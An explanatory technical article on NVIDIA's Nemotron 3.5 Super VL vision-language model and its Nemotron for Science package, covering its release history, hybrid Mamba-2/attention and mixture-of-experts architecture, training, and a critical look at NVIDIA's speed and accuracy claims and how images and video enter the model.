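# Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as an open vision-language model for scientific work

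## What NVIDIA released in October and November 2026

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is an open vision-language model that takes in text, images, documents and video, and answers in text. NVIDIA released it on 15 October 2026 for general business and software work, then presented it again on 16 November as the core of Nemotron for Science, a package for researchers. Anyone may download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further, subject to a licence.

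VL stands for "vision-language", meaning that the model takes images as well as text and answers in text. A chemist can show such a model a chromatogram, the trace of peaks that an instrument draws as it separates a mixture, and ask at what time the tallest peak appears. With a text-only model, somebody has to read the peaks off and type them in first. But much scientific material can be given to a model as text, such as a molecular formula, a table of measurements or an exam question. A model can therefore do well on scientific tests without receiving any images, so a laboratory that wants its chromatograms read needs to know whether a score comes from a test that included them.

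### The October release: a model for enterprise agents

NVIDIA aimed the October release at businesses. In the accompanying technical post, NVIDIA (2026) presents the model as a basis for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. NVIDIA's examples include a customer-service agent that follows a company's returns policy, a document agent that interprets tables and page layouts, and agents that test code or check claims across websites. The post's opening account of the model's uses mentions research agents that connect evidence from several sources, but not laboratory work. A scientific agent would work the same way. If asked whether a compound dissolves in water, it might search the literature, run a simulation, find that the two disagree and propose a measurement to settle the question.

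With a single vision-language model, a team that works with both text and images doesn't have to run two models and pass the context of the task back and forth between them.

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It uses only 12 billion of them at a time, called its active parameters, and the selection changes with every token. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, or a small region of an image. In a chemistry paper, "acid" might be one token, "acetylsalicylic" several, and a figure many. Running the model takes roughly as much computation as running a 12-billion-parameter model, but a laboratory's machine still has to hold all 120 billion parameters in memory.

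NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes extending the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, to one million tokens. A research article of 8,000 words comes to somewhat more than 10,000 tokens, so several dozen articles would fit in the window, and an agent could compare their methods sections without first splitting the articles into pieces. Fitting the articles in the window does not guarantee that the model can reliably find one reaction temperature among them.

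NVIDIA released the model with open weights, so anyone may download and run it. A drug company can therefore ask it about an unpatented compound without sending the structure to an outside service. NVIDIA also published much of the training data, which an open-weправа release does not require. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reported that the company trained the model on about 26 trillion tokens, then on 3.8 million examples and in 100 open environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The datasets Dotson names in the release cover tool use, finance, instruction following, long contexts, safety, fairness and vision-language understanding, but none is a science dataset.

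### Where the model sits in its family

NVIDIA (2025) announced Nemotron 3, the current generation of its open models, on 15 December 2025 in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra, and released Nano that day. Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same 120 billion parameters and 12 billion active as the later VL model, followed on 11 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the family from August, dates the 550-billion-parameter Ultra to June and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 11 August. Lightning is a small text model for quick routine steps, with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active. The October launch added two models called Bolt for local machines. Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB derives from Super VL, also accepts images, and fits into 24 gigabytes of memory because NVIDIA stores its parameters at very low precision. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*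 (2026), compares its scores with those of Super VL. Bolt E4B 4GB, due later in October, is for wearables, cars and other small devices.

Super VL started from the parameters of Nemotron 3 Super, a text model. Until October, the main Nemotron 3 model that accepted images was Nano Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model from April 2026 that also accepts audio. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the new model remained text-only through all the large training runs and acquired vision in post-training, the shorter phase that shapes a model for particular tasks. The paper lists special stages for Indian languages, long contexts and software engineering, but none for a natural science. When NVIDIA launched the text-only Nemotron 3 Super in March, it already named two life-science organisations, Edison Scientific and Lila Sciences, that would use it in agents for literature search and data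 science. Lila Sciences is also among the November partners.

On 1 December NVIDIA announced a successor, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027, together with Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model that makes quick choices for agents. Super VL was still the newest Super model that a laboratory could download in early December 2026, despite some headlines announcing the debut of Nemotron 4 Super.

### What the November package contains

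NVIDIA's announcement of 16 November consists of a press release and a technical post. The press release lists the model, scientific evaluations, a chemistry dataset and recipes for further training. The technical post (NVIDIA, 2026) adds the software that the recipes need.

| Part of Nemotron for Science | What it is | New in November? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | The general vision-language model | No, released on 15 October |
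| Scientific evaluations | Scores of four models on 11 science benchmarks | Published with the technical post |
| LitmusBench v0.2 | Nearly 50,000 chemistry questions for testing and training | Yes |
| Post-training recipes | Instructions for adapting the model to a scientific task, with a worked example | Yes |
| NeMo Gym and NeMo RL | NVIDIA's software for building training environments and running the training | No, in use by August |

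Nemotron for Science included no new model weights. NVIDIA calls the dataset and recipes "new" and describes the rest as "scientific applications" of the existing model. The technical post mentions "models" in the plural, but the only one it introduces as part of the package is Super VL, and its download link leads to a checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) with the same name as one in the October technical report. Laboratories therefore get a general model and the means to specialise it, but have to do that work themselves.

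LitmusBench draws on molecular properties and on experimental data from drug discovery. Its questions concern matters such as how soluble a molecule is and how the human body processes it. (The technical post calls the dataset "V2.0", but its link goes to v0.2, the number in the press release.)

The recipe's worked example is about drug metabolism. The model receives a starting molecule and the enzyme that acts on it, and has to predict the resulting molecule. The records come from MetxBioDB, a database of experimentally confirmed reactions of this kind, and give each molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of text. Aspirin in SMILES is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`. The letters are carbon and oxygen atoms, an equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, the two 1s mark where a ring closes, and the hydrogens are implied. Enzymes in the body split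 aspirin and leave salicylic acid, `OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, which is the same line without its first six characters.

NVIDIA offers two kinds of post-training, and the aspirin reaction illustrates both. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. One example pairs aspirin and its enzyme with the correct line for salicylic acid, and training on thousands of similar pairs adjusts the parameters to make the correct lines more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For aspirin, the program could score each proposed molecule by how closely it matches salicylic acid. NVIDIA's recipe measures improvement by this sort of molecular similarity. Fine-tuning requires someone to supply the good answers, including any reasoning the model is to imitate. Reinforcement learning can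 work with just a reliable way of scoring answers, which a database of confirmed reactions provides.

The metabolism example in NVIDIA's recipe uses only text for input and output, although NVIDIA introduces the recipe by saying that scientific agents take on "increasingly visual workflows". The example gives aspirin as a line of SMILES text, so it doesn't test vision the way a drawing of the molecule, a hexagon with two branches, would. Nemotron 3 Super could have attempted the whole exercise in March.

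### NVIDIA's case for open models, and its interest in them

NVIDIA's first argument to scientists is that they can use post-training to adapt the model to work such as chemistry experiments or protein design. A general model has not been trained on a laboratory's unpublished measurements or its way of naming samples. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the laboratory having enough good records to train on and people who can run the training.

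Another argument is control over data. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, describes models that organisations can customise with local data and run on infrastructure they control. Dotson says the model can run behind an organisation's firewall. A hospital with patient scans, or a company with compounds it has not yet patented, may choose a model for this reason before looking at benchmarks.

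NVIDIA also argues for the model on cost. An agent may call its model thousands of times over several hours, and most of those calls are routine, so the price of an ordinary call matters more than performance on the hardest one. In August, NVIDIA described this in *LLM Info* as an economic argument "rather than a claim to top a leaderboard". By November, it was also advertising "frontier level accuracy" on scientific benchmarks for the model as downloaded. Speed and hardware prices are relevant to the cost argument, but only test results can support the accuracy claim.

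All of this would apply to any capable model with open weights. NVIDIA compares Super VL with Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a laboratory could keep its data in-house just as well with Qwen. The case for open models is strong, but a laboratory choosing among them still needs to know how good Super VL is.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the model because it earns its money from the machines. The press release for Nemotron for Science promotes DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and NVIDIA's data-centre systems as the places to run the model. Two weeks later Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, recommended DGX Spark and two other NVIDIA machines for running open models, fine-tuning them and retraining them on company data. NVIDIA's August overview of the Nemotron family lists only the company's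 own processors. The investor site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science*, calls the free dataset "effectively a loss leader" that steers demand for computing towards NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA does not describe it that way, but the interpretation fits what the company sells. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, connects the push towards local machines with a fall in the price of renting processors in Asia.

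A company can give away a good model to sell computers, but that motive affects how far to trust the figures, because NVIDIA gains from high scores and, as it acknowledges in *LLM Info*, ran most of the published Nemotron benchmarks itself. It adds that publishing the recipes lets others repeat a test but does not make the result an independent measurement. It advises anyone who cites a score to name who ran the test, on which checkpoint, with what software and when.

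## How the language model works and what makes it fast

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL writes an answer one token after another by passing vectors through a stack of 88 layers. NVIDIA designed the stack so that each pass takes little computation and memory. Most of the layers that connect a token to earlier text use a fixed amount of memory, however long the text is. The model uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, and a small additional network lets a single pass produce several tokens.

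The model started from the parameters of Nemotron 3 Super, so the dimensions in NVIDIA's March report on that model still apply. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* mentions eight attention layers and 40 expert layers with 512 experts each, which fits the March design.

### One token's path through the network

To process a token such as "acid" in a chemistry paper, the model first looks up its vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, in a table with one row for each of the 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary. Each layer then computes an adjustment to the vector and adds it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities.

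Of the 88 layers, 40 are Mamba-2 layers and eight are attention layers. Both kinds bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "acid" is different after "nitric" than after "acetylsalicylic". The other 40 are expert layers, which process each token's vector separately. Mamba-2 and expert layers alternate through most of the stack, with the attention layers inserted one at a time.

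Multiplying out the published dimensions shows where the parameters are:

| Part of the network | Layers | Parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts that only some tokens use | 40 | 112.7 | 4.8 |
| Other parts of the expert layers | 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mamba-2 layers | 40 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Attention layers | 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Vocabulary tables at input and output | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |
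| Total | 88 | 120.7 | 12.8 |

The totals come within 0.1 billion of NVIDIA's figures of 120.6 billion total and 12.7 billion active parameters. The downloadable model has slightly more, 124.5 billion, because it includes the vision encoder and the network that drafts tokens ahead. The attention layers hold very few of the parameters, but they account for all the memory that grows with the length of the text.

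### Mamba-2 layers and their fixed memory

A Mamba-2 layer keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. For each new token it updates the state and then computes an output from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the data from the current token, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. Bₜ determines where in the state the new data goes, and Cₜ determines which parts of the state enter the output. The layer computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token, so it can preserve the state through a run of filler words and change it more at an important word.

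If A stayed at 0.99, 37% of a token's contribution would remain after 100 more tokens, and 0.004% after 1,000. With A at 0.9999, 37% would remain after 10,000. A layer has 128 states, each with its own value of A, so some can hold information about the current sentence while others retain the article's subject.

Each of these states is a table of 64 by 128 numbers. That makes about one million numbers per layer and 42 million across the 40 layers, or 84 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The update replaces the old state with one of the same size, so the memory these layers need and the work for each new token stay the same however many tokens came before.

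The disadvantage is that a long text has to fit into the same 42 million numbers as a short one. If a chemist gives the model forty articles and then asks for a melting point from the third, the Mamba-2 layers will have processed that value before the question arrived, and by then their states may retain almost nothing of it.

### Why eight attention layers remain

An attention layer keeps separate data for every earlier token. From each token's vector it computes a query, a key and a value, and it stores the key and the value. It then compares the current token's query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match:

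yₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢvᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√128) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√128)

Here 128 is the length of a query or key, and the sums run over the tokens up to the current one. The question about the melting point can therefore put most of its weight on a few tokens from the third article, no matter how many articles follow it. NVIDIA calls these layers "global anchors" and keeps them for this kind of long-range connection.

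The store of keys and values is the attention cache. Each attention layer has 32 sets of queries but only two sets of keys and values, which the queries share. The cache for one token therefore contains

2 (key and value) × 2 sets × 128 numbers × 8 layers = 4,096 numbers.

At 8 bits per number, a million tokens take up 4.1 gigabytes, and a single article of 11,000 tokens takes up 45 megabytes. At 16 bits the million tokens need 8.2 gigabytes. If the 40 Mamba-2 layers were attention layers of the same shape, the 8-bit figure would be 24.6 gigabytes. Every simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, so a smaller one lets more users or agents share a GPU. (NVIDIA's March report describes the growth of the cache as quadratic. The cache grows in proportion to the text. What grows quadratically is the total work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.)

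The cache makes distant details available, but the model can still retrieve the wrong one. On MRCR-128k, where the model must find one of several nearly identical passages by its position, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports 80% accuracy with two candidates, 64% with four and 38% with eight. Asking for the fifth of eight similar syntheses in a methods section would be difficult in much the same way.

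On NVIDIA's two other long-context tests, the model came first of seven at tracing connections through a long list of links, with 89.7%, and last at answering questions about sets of real documents totalling around 100,000 tokens, with 68.6%. The document test is closer to a literature review. It is unclear from these scores whether having few attention layers caused the weaker result, since the Qwen models that did better also combine attention with another type of layer.

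### Experts that work on a shorter vector

A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Each of Nemotron's expert layers has 512. A small component called the router scores the experts against the token's vector and selects 22, and the layer combines their outputs. A separate shared expert processes every token. No expert has an assigned subject such as chemistry; the division of work emerges during training.

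An ordinary expert consists mainly of two matrices of d × m numbers, where d is the length of the token's vector and m is the expert's inner width. With few users, reading these matrices from memory takes most of the time. With many users and the experts spread over several GPUs, sending vectors between the GPUs becomes the bottleneck. Both steps take time proportional to d.

NVIDIA's LatentMoE design reduces d. One matrix shrinks the token's vector from d = 4,096 numbers to ℓ = 1,024, the selected experts work on the short vector, and another matrix enlarges their combined output to 4,096 again. With K = 22 experts and m = 2,688, the parameters that one token needs in one layer are:

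- Ordinary experts: 2Kdm ≈ 484 million
- LatentMoE: 2Kℓm + 2dℓ ≈ 121 million + 8 million = 129 million

The number of parameters in the experts and the amount of data sent between GPUs both fall by a factor of d/ℓ = 4. Shrinking and enlarging the vector takes an extra 8 million parameters, so the overall reduction in parameters is a factor of about 3.7.

NVIDIA uses the saving to add experts while keeping the amount of computation roughly the same. Multiplying both the total and the selected number of experts by d/ℓ cancels the reduction, so running 22 of 512 experts takes about as much computation as running five or six of 128 full-width experts. Six experts can be chosen from 128 in roughly 5 billion ways, while 22 can be chosen from 512 in about 10³⁸ ways. NVIDIA argues that having more combinations makes the model more accurate for the same amount of computation. Below some length, which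 depends on the task, the shortened vector loses information that the experts need. The router and the shared expert still use all 4,096 numbers.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

In speculative decoding, a small network drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks the whole draft in one pass. This saves time when a GPU serves only a few users, because it then spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. The GPU can use the parameters it has just read to check all the drafted tokens, so checking them takes about as long as writing one.

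Nemotron drafts text with a built-in multi-token prediction (MTP) head, which works from the main model's internal vectors. Suppose the model is writing aspirin in SMILES and has reached `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1`. The head might draft `C(`, `=O` and `)N`. In one pass, the main model accepts the first two pieces, rejects `)N` and supplies `)O` instead, producing three pieces in total. The rule for accepting and rejecting pieces leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged, so drafting affects the speed of an answer without changing its quality.

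If each drafted token has the same probability a of acceptance, the average yield is easy to calculate. The main model always supplies one token. The pass yields a second if the first drafted token is accepted, with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on up to the draft length k:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 3, this gives (1 − 0.4096) / 0.2, or about 2.95 tokens per pass. Drafting seven tokens would raise the yield to 4.16, but it could not exceed 5 at any draft length. Longer drafts also take more time to generate, so beyond some length they stop being worthwhile.

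NVIDIA measured an average of 4.61 tokens per pass with seven drafted tokens and random sampling, which corresponds to an acceptance probability of about 0.83 if it is the same for every drafted token. The probability actually falls along the draft, because the head has to build on its own guesses. The gain is also smaller for science than for coding. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives 4.05 tokens per pass for science and engineering questions and 5.44 for coding.

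Much of this performance comes from training the head separately. In ordinary training, the head receives the main model's correct internal vectors, but in use it increasingly depends on vectors from its own earlier steps. NVIDIA therefore mixed vectors from different drafting steps into the training. After finishing the main model, NVIDIA froze its parameters and trained the head again to match the main model's probabilities, which raised the yield from 3.79 to 4.61 tokens.

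Mamba-2 layers make speculative decoding harder. When the main model rejects a token, an attention layer can simply discard that token's keys and values, but a Mamba-2 layer has already mixed the token into its state. The straightforward solution is to save a full state after every drafted token, which takes up memory and time. NVIDIA's alternative saves one older state and the small inputs that have arrived since. Two steps after a saved state h₀, for example, the layer can reconstruct

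h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

and drop the last input if the main model rejects it. The research group of Tri Dao, one of the inventors of Mamba-2, developed the same method independently under the name ReplaySSM. In NVIDIA's tests on one GPU it increased total output by 5 to 6%.

When an agent sends the same articles and conversation history at every turn, serving software can reuse its earlier work on that text. But a saved Mamba-2 state takes as much space as the attention cache for about 4,000 tokens, so the software saves states only at wide intervals. To resume drafting, it may have to reprocess thousands of tokens from the last saved state. NVIDIA added an option to save another state near the end of the reused text, which can cut the reprocessing to 16 tokens.

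For machines with few simultaneous users, NVIDIA also released LiLiCorr, a separate drafter with 1.13 billion parameters. LiLiCorr drafts seven tokens in one pass, while the MTP head needs seven passes. Drafting tokens in parallel can produce words that don't fit together. For example, if a sentence could continue with "sodium chloride" or "potassium bromide", choosing the most likely word for each position separately might give "sodium bromide".

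LiLiCorr therefore keeps eight candidates for each position and scores every pair of neighbours. It computes two vectors for each candidate, o for its link to the next position and i for its link to the previous one. The score for candidate p followed by candidate q is

φ(p, q) = 8 cos(oₚ, i_q)

where the cosine is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Moving from left to right, LiLiCorr selects the candidate that best fits the one before it, or samples according to the scores.

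With the 4-bit version of the main model and random sampling, LiLiCorr yields 4.37 tokens per pass, slightly fewer than the MTP head's 4.52, so its advantage must come from drafting faster. LiLiCorr uses only the latest 8,192 tokens of the text, and nearly all of NVIDIA's test prompts fit within that limit. The result may therefore be too optimistic for someone working with long articles, although a poor draft would only slow the answer down.

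### What changed from Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens of text, first on 20 trillion chosen for breadth and then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. These make up nearly all of the 26 trillion tokens that Dotson reported for the new model.

Most of the rest is a trillion tokens of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities of a larger one, here the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a paper reads "dissolved in ethanol", ordinary training rewards only "ethanol", while the larger model's probabilities also show that "methanol" was plausible and "granite" was not.

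The special training stages were much smaller, with 100 billion tokens for Indian languages, 35 billion for long contexts and 65 billion for software engineering. The model's ability to use its million-token window depends on this training as much as on its layers. The software stage used sequences of at most 256,000 tokens, and it lowered the model's score on RULER, a retrieval test, from 79.9 to 33.5 at a million tokens. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised the score to 81.0.

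Science plays a larger part in post-training. NVIDIA used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write new worked solutions to its mathematics and science problems, and discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. After a general round of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained several specialist versions of the model. The reasoning specialist was trained on 25,600 problems, 90% of them in science, and another model graded its answers. Separate specialists covered images and video, so the emphasis on science doesn't show that the model was trained on scientific images.

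NVIDIA then combined the specialists' abilities in a single model by a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject provides its own probability for each token. The training signal for a token is

log p(specialist) − log p(model).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the model gives it 0.1, the signal is about +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is about −1.39. The reasoning specialist handled a quarter of the prompts in the first stage and none in the second, which focused on chat and vision.

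The combined model also writes much shorter answers, which makes it faster. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the average answer on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, fell from 11,800 tokens to 3,300. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual reasoning, the share of attempts that hit the output limit fell from 39% to 1.9%. Answers on SciCode, a text-based test of scientific programming, shortened only from 7,200 tokens to 6,500.

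### The speed claims

In the October technical post, NVIDIA claims more than 600 tokens a second and "up to 5x higher throughput for agentic tasks" on a single GPU than other open models of similar size. It supports both claims with one chart of output speeds with 100,000 input tokens. The figure for Nemotron comes from a service run by the hosting company Baseten. The fivefold difference is with one rival, Inkling Small, which would therefore produce around 120 tokens a second.

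Output speed is how fast one user receives an answer, while throughput is how much a GPU produces for all its users. A hosting company can increase output speed by putting fewer users on each GPU, but then each token costs more. The chart supports the claim that Baseten's service is fast, but it doesn't establish a fivefold advantage in throughput, and the caption doesn't identify the hardware.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports throughput from an NVIDIA simulation of agents that start with a shared text of 51,200 tokens and work through 20 turns, each with 2,048 new input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. With 64 agents on one GB200, a data-centre GPU, the model produced 4,856 tokens a second in total and about 90 for each agent. With 128 agents, the total rose to 5,728, but each agent received only 49. A laboratory that plans to run dozens of agents on one GPU should expect speeds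 per agent in this range, far below 600 tokens a second.

Comparisons with other models vary just as much with the conditions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own throughput test of Nemotron 3 Super against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table sets its result beside NVIDIA's:

| Measured by | Nemotron model | Compared with | Tokens in and out | Throughput ratio |
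|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, March | 3 Super | gpt-oss-120b | 8,000 in, 64,000 out | Up to 2.2 |
| Artificial Analysis, March | 3 Super | gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 in, 2,000 out | About 1.1 |
| NVIDIA, March | 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | 8,000 in, 64,000 out | Up to 7.5 |
| NVIDIA, October | 3.5 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | 20 turns, as above | 2.34 |
| NVIDIA, October | 3.5 Super | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 20 turns, as above | 1.90 |

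The speed advantage over gpt-oss-120b shrinks from 120% to 10% when the input is long and the output short, probably because speculative decoding and a small cache help most with generating output, while this second test mainly involved processing input. Extracting data from articles is closer to the second test. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports output speeds of 442 and 278 tokens a second for the same two models, a ratio of 1.6.

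The ratio of 7.5 reflects number formats as well as design, because NVIDIA ran its own model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and Qwen in a 16-bit one. With both at 16 bits, NVIDIA's chart shows Nemotron about twice as fast. The October ratios may have the same problem. NVIDIA says the caption on their chart gives the precision and system configuration, but the caption gives neither. Switching from 16 bits to NVFP4 makes Nemotron itself 2.43 times as fast, so if Qwen ran at 16 bits, the number format alone could explain the whole difference in the October results.

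NVIDIA attributes its lead over the Qwen models to the smaller attention cache, the higher yield from drafting and the shorter vectors sent between experts. Each explanation follows from the design, but NVIDIA based them on its internal performance model, not on tests that changed one feature at a time. Buyers also cannot compare the 600 tokens a second directly with the speeds on Artificial Analysis's model pages, which average single requests with multi-turn agent work.

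How long a researcher waits for a result depends as much on the length of the answer as on the model's speed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions in text, the model writes about 14,400 tokens per question, most of them reasoning. That takes 24 seconds at 600 tokens a second and 2 minutes 40 seconds at 90. Across a range of tests, a medium-effort setting uses less than half as many tokens but lowers accuracy by about 9%.

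## How images, pages and video enter the model

Super VL's language layers work on vectors of 4,096 numbers, so an image has to become a series of such vectors before the model can answer questions about it. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the pixels into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts these to the language model's format. The language layers then process the resulting image tokens and the text tokens together in one sequence.

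*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* identifies the encoder as C-RADIO, NVIDIA's family of vision encoders. The patch size, token limits and video method below come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) and describe that earlier model, which uses C-RADIOv4-H. Super VL probably works in much the same way, since NVIDIA reused Omni's vision training data and its method for initializing the projector, but Super VL's limits could be different.

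The vision encoder and projector make up less than 1% of Super VL's parameters. Bolt 74B reuses Super VL's encoder, and according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, the encoder and projector together take up 1.68 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which works out to 840 million parameters.

### From pixels to patches

Omni's software resizes each image, keeping its proportions, so that it can be cut into between 1,024 and 13,312 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For a square image, these limits correspond to sides of 512 and 1,840 pixels.

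After the encoder has processed the patches, the model merges each block of two by two into one token. (NVIDIA gives the limits in "visual tokens", but counts them before merging.) A token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and an image of width W and height H yields about

W × H / 1,024 tokens, with a minimum of 256 and a maximum of 3,328.

A US letter page scanned at 200 dots per inch measures 1,700 by 2,200 pixels, which would give 14,609 patches, or about 3,650 tokens. This is slightly over the limit, so the software shrinks the page to around 1,620 by 2,100 pixels, or about 3,300 tokens. The table shows the same page at four scanning resolutions and how many such pages would fit in Super VL's one-million-token window if Omni's limits apply.

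| Scan (dots per inch) | Size in pixels | Tokens without a limit | Tokens with Omni's limit | Pages per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 850 × 1,100 | 910 | 910 | 1,100 |
| 150 | 1,275 × 1,650 | 2,050 | 2,050 | 490 |
| 200 | 1,700 × 2,200 | 3,650 | 3,330 | 300 |
| 300 | 2,550 × 3,300 | 8,220 | 3,330 | 300 |

Scanning at 300 dots per inch instead of 200 gains almost nothing, because both pages end up at about 190.

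Supplying text as page images takes more tokens than supplying it directly. A 12-page article with 11,000 tokens of text takes up 40,000 tokens as page images, so the context window holds about 25 such articles as images or 90 as text. Much software extracts the text from a PDF and sends only that to the model, which bypasses the encoder and leaves out the figures. Anyone who tests a model on "documents" should check whether it received page images or extracted text.

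The model probably also works less well with 300 page images than with fewer. NVIDIA trained the text-only base model on sequences of a million tokens, but the fine-tuning that introduced images used sequences of at most 524,288 tokens, enough for about 157 pages at the highest resolution. Some training documents ran to hundreds of pages, so the longest ones probably had fewer tokens per page. In NVIDIA's test on long documents, the model received up to 100 page images at a time, which filled at most a third of the context window. That is still far more than the four document images of about 1,000 by 2,000 pixels that NVIDIA (2025) said its October 2025 vision-language model, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, could handle.

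Nano V2 VL also divided images differently. According to NVIDIA, it resized each image so that both sides were multiples of 512 pixels, then cut it into square tiles of that size. Each tile gave 256 tokens after merging. In training, the model accepted up to 12 tiles, plus a thumbnail of the whole image to show its layout. The letter page would become three tiles by four, or 1,536 by 2,048 pixels, which would slightly distort its proportions.

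Twelve tiles and a thumbnail take 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens, exactly Omni's maximum. Omni uses the same number of tokens for a single image, so it can keep about 8% more pixels and the original proportions. It also avoids splitting a figure, such as a chromatogram, between two tiles, which would require the language model to connect the halves.

### From patches to the language model's vectors

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a matrix to get an initial vector for the patch, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the vectors for all the patches through 32 layers. In each layer, attention lets every patch use information from the others, which helps to distinguish a short vertical line that is the digit 1 from one that is a tick mark on a graph's axis.

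The encoder receives only the image, so it produces the same vectors whether the user asks for the title of a graph or the height of its third peak. It cannot use more of them for the third peak when the question is about that peak.

The model then joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end, an operation called pixel shuffle, and the projector f turns the long vector into one token:

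z = f([p₁; p₂; p₃; p₄])

In Super VL, z has the same length as a word's vector. Joining the vectors doesn't itself lose information, but the encoder and projector can, because NVIDIA trained them to help the language model produce correct text, not to preserve the image. A faint smudge that never affected an answer in training may barely affect z, even if it's the spot a chemist is looking for.

If a user supplies the scanned page and asks for the melting point in its table, the sequence contains about 3,300 image tokens followed by about a dozen text tokens. The attention layers can compare the question with each image token, as they would with earlier words. The model has no separate step for transcribing the page first.

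### Where a still image loses detail

Resizing causes the most predictable loss of detail, which no later step can restore. Under Omni's limit, a micrograph of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels shrinks to about 1,840 by 1,840, so a bacterium 10 pixels long shrinks to 4.5 pixels.

A figure loses more detail when it is supplied as part of a page than when it is supplied as a separate image. For example, a chromatogram that is 80 millimetres wide and covers 30 minutes is about 600 pixels wide on a page at 190 dots per inch. That is 20 pixels per minute, so two peaks six seconds apart are separated by two pixels. If the chemist exports the chromatogram from the instrument software as an image 1,800 pixels wide, the same peaks are six pixels apart, and the image may still take fewer tokens than the page.

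After merging, one token covers a square about 4.3 millimetres wide on the scanned page, enough for two or three characters of ordinary print. Its vector has to represent all of them, along with any subscript or decimal point. How much of that detail survives depends on what the encoder and projector learned to keep, so it can't be calculated from the number of pixels, as the effect of resizing can.

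V* tests how well models answer questions about small details in high-resolution images. In NVIDIA's own evaluation, without a tool for searching the image, Super VL answered 85.6% correctly. Its closest rivals, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, scored 91.1% and 93.0%. It is unclear from these scores whether the encoder or the language model is responsible for the difference.

Cropping can recover some of the detail. If the software keeps the original image, the model can request a part of it, which is then encoded as a new image. A crop of an 80 by 60 millimetre figure from a page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 945 by 709 pixels. It needs only 650 tokens and is not scaled down, so the chromatogram now has more than 31 pixels per minute.

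NVIDIA trained Super VL to use image tools with examples of cropping, rotating and zooming from Kimi K3 and an earlier version, K2.6. In later reinforcement learning, NVIDIA kept questions that were nearly impossible to answer without such tools and penalised repeated or malformed calls. The model can only issue a call for a crop, so a laboratory has to connect software that makes it. Without that software, the model receives only the reduced version of an uploaded micrograph.

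### Video: sampling, pairing and dropping

Omni converts a video into a limited number of frames before encoding them. Its model card, NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 nano omni 30b a3b reasoning* (2026), gives a maximum video length of two minutes. The suggested sampling rate is one frame per second for 1080p video, up to 128 frames, and two per second for lower resolutions such as 720p, up to 256 frames.

For Super VL, NVIDIA used 64 frames per video in reinforcement learning on video questions and 256 frames in a test of the resulting specialist model. If a chemist films a reaction for ten minutes, 256 evenly spaced frames are 2.3 seconds apart. A half-second flash will usually fall between two frames, so no frame will show it.

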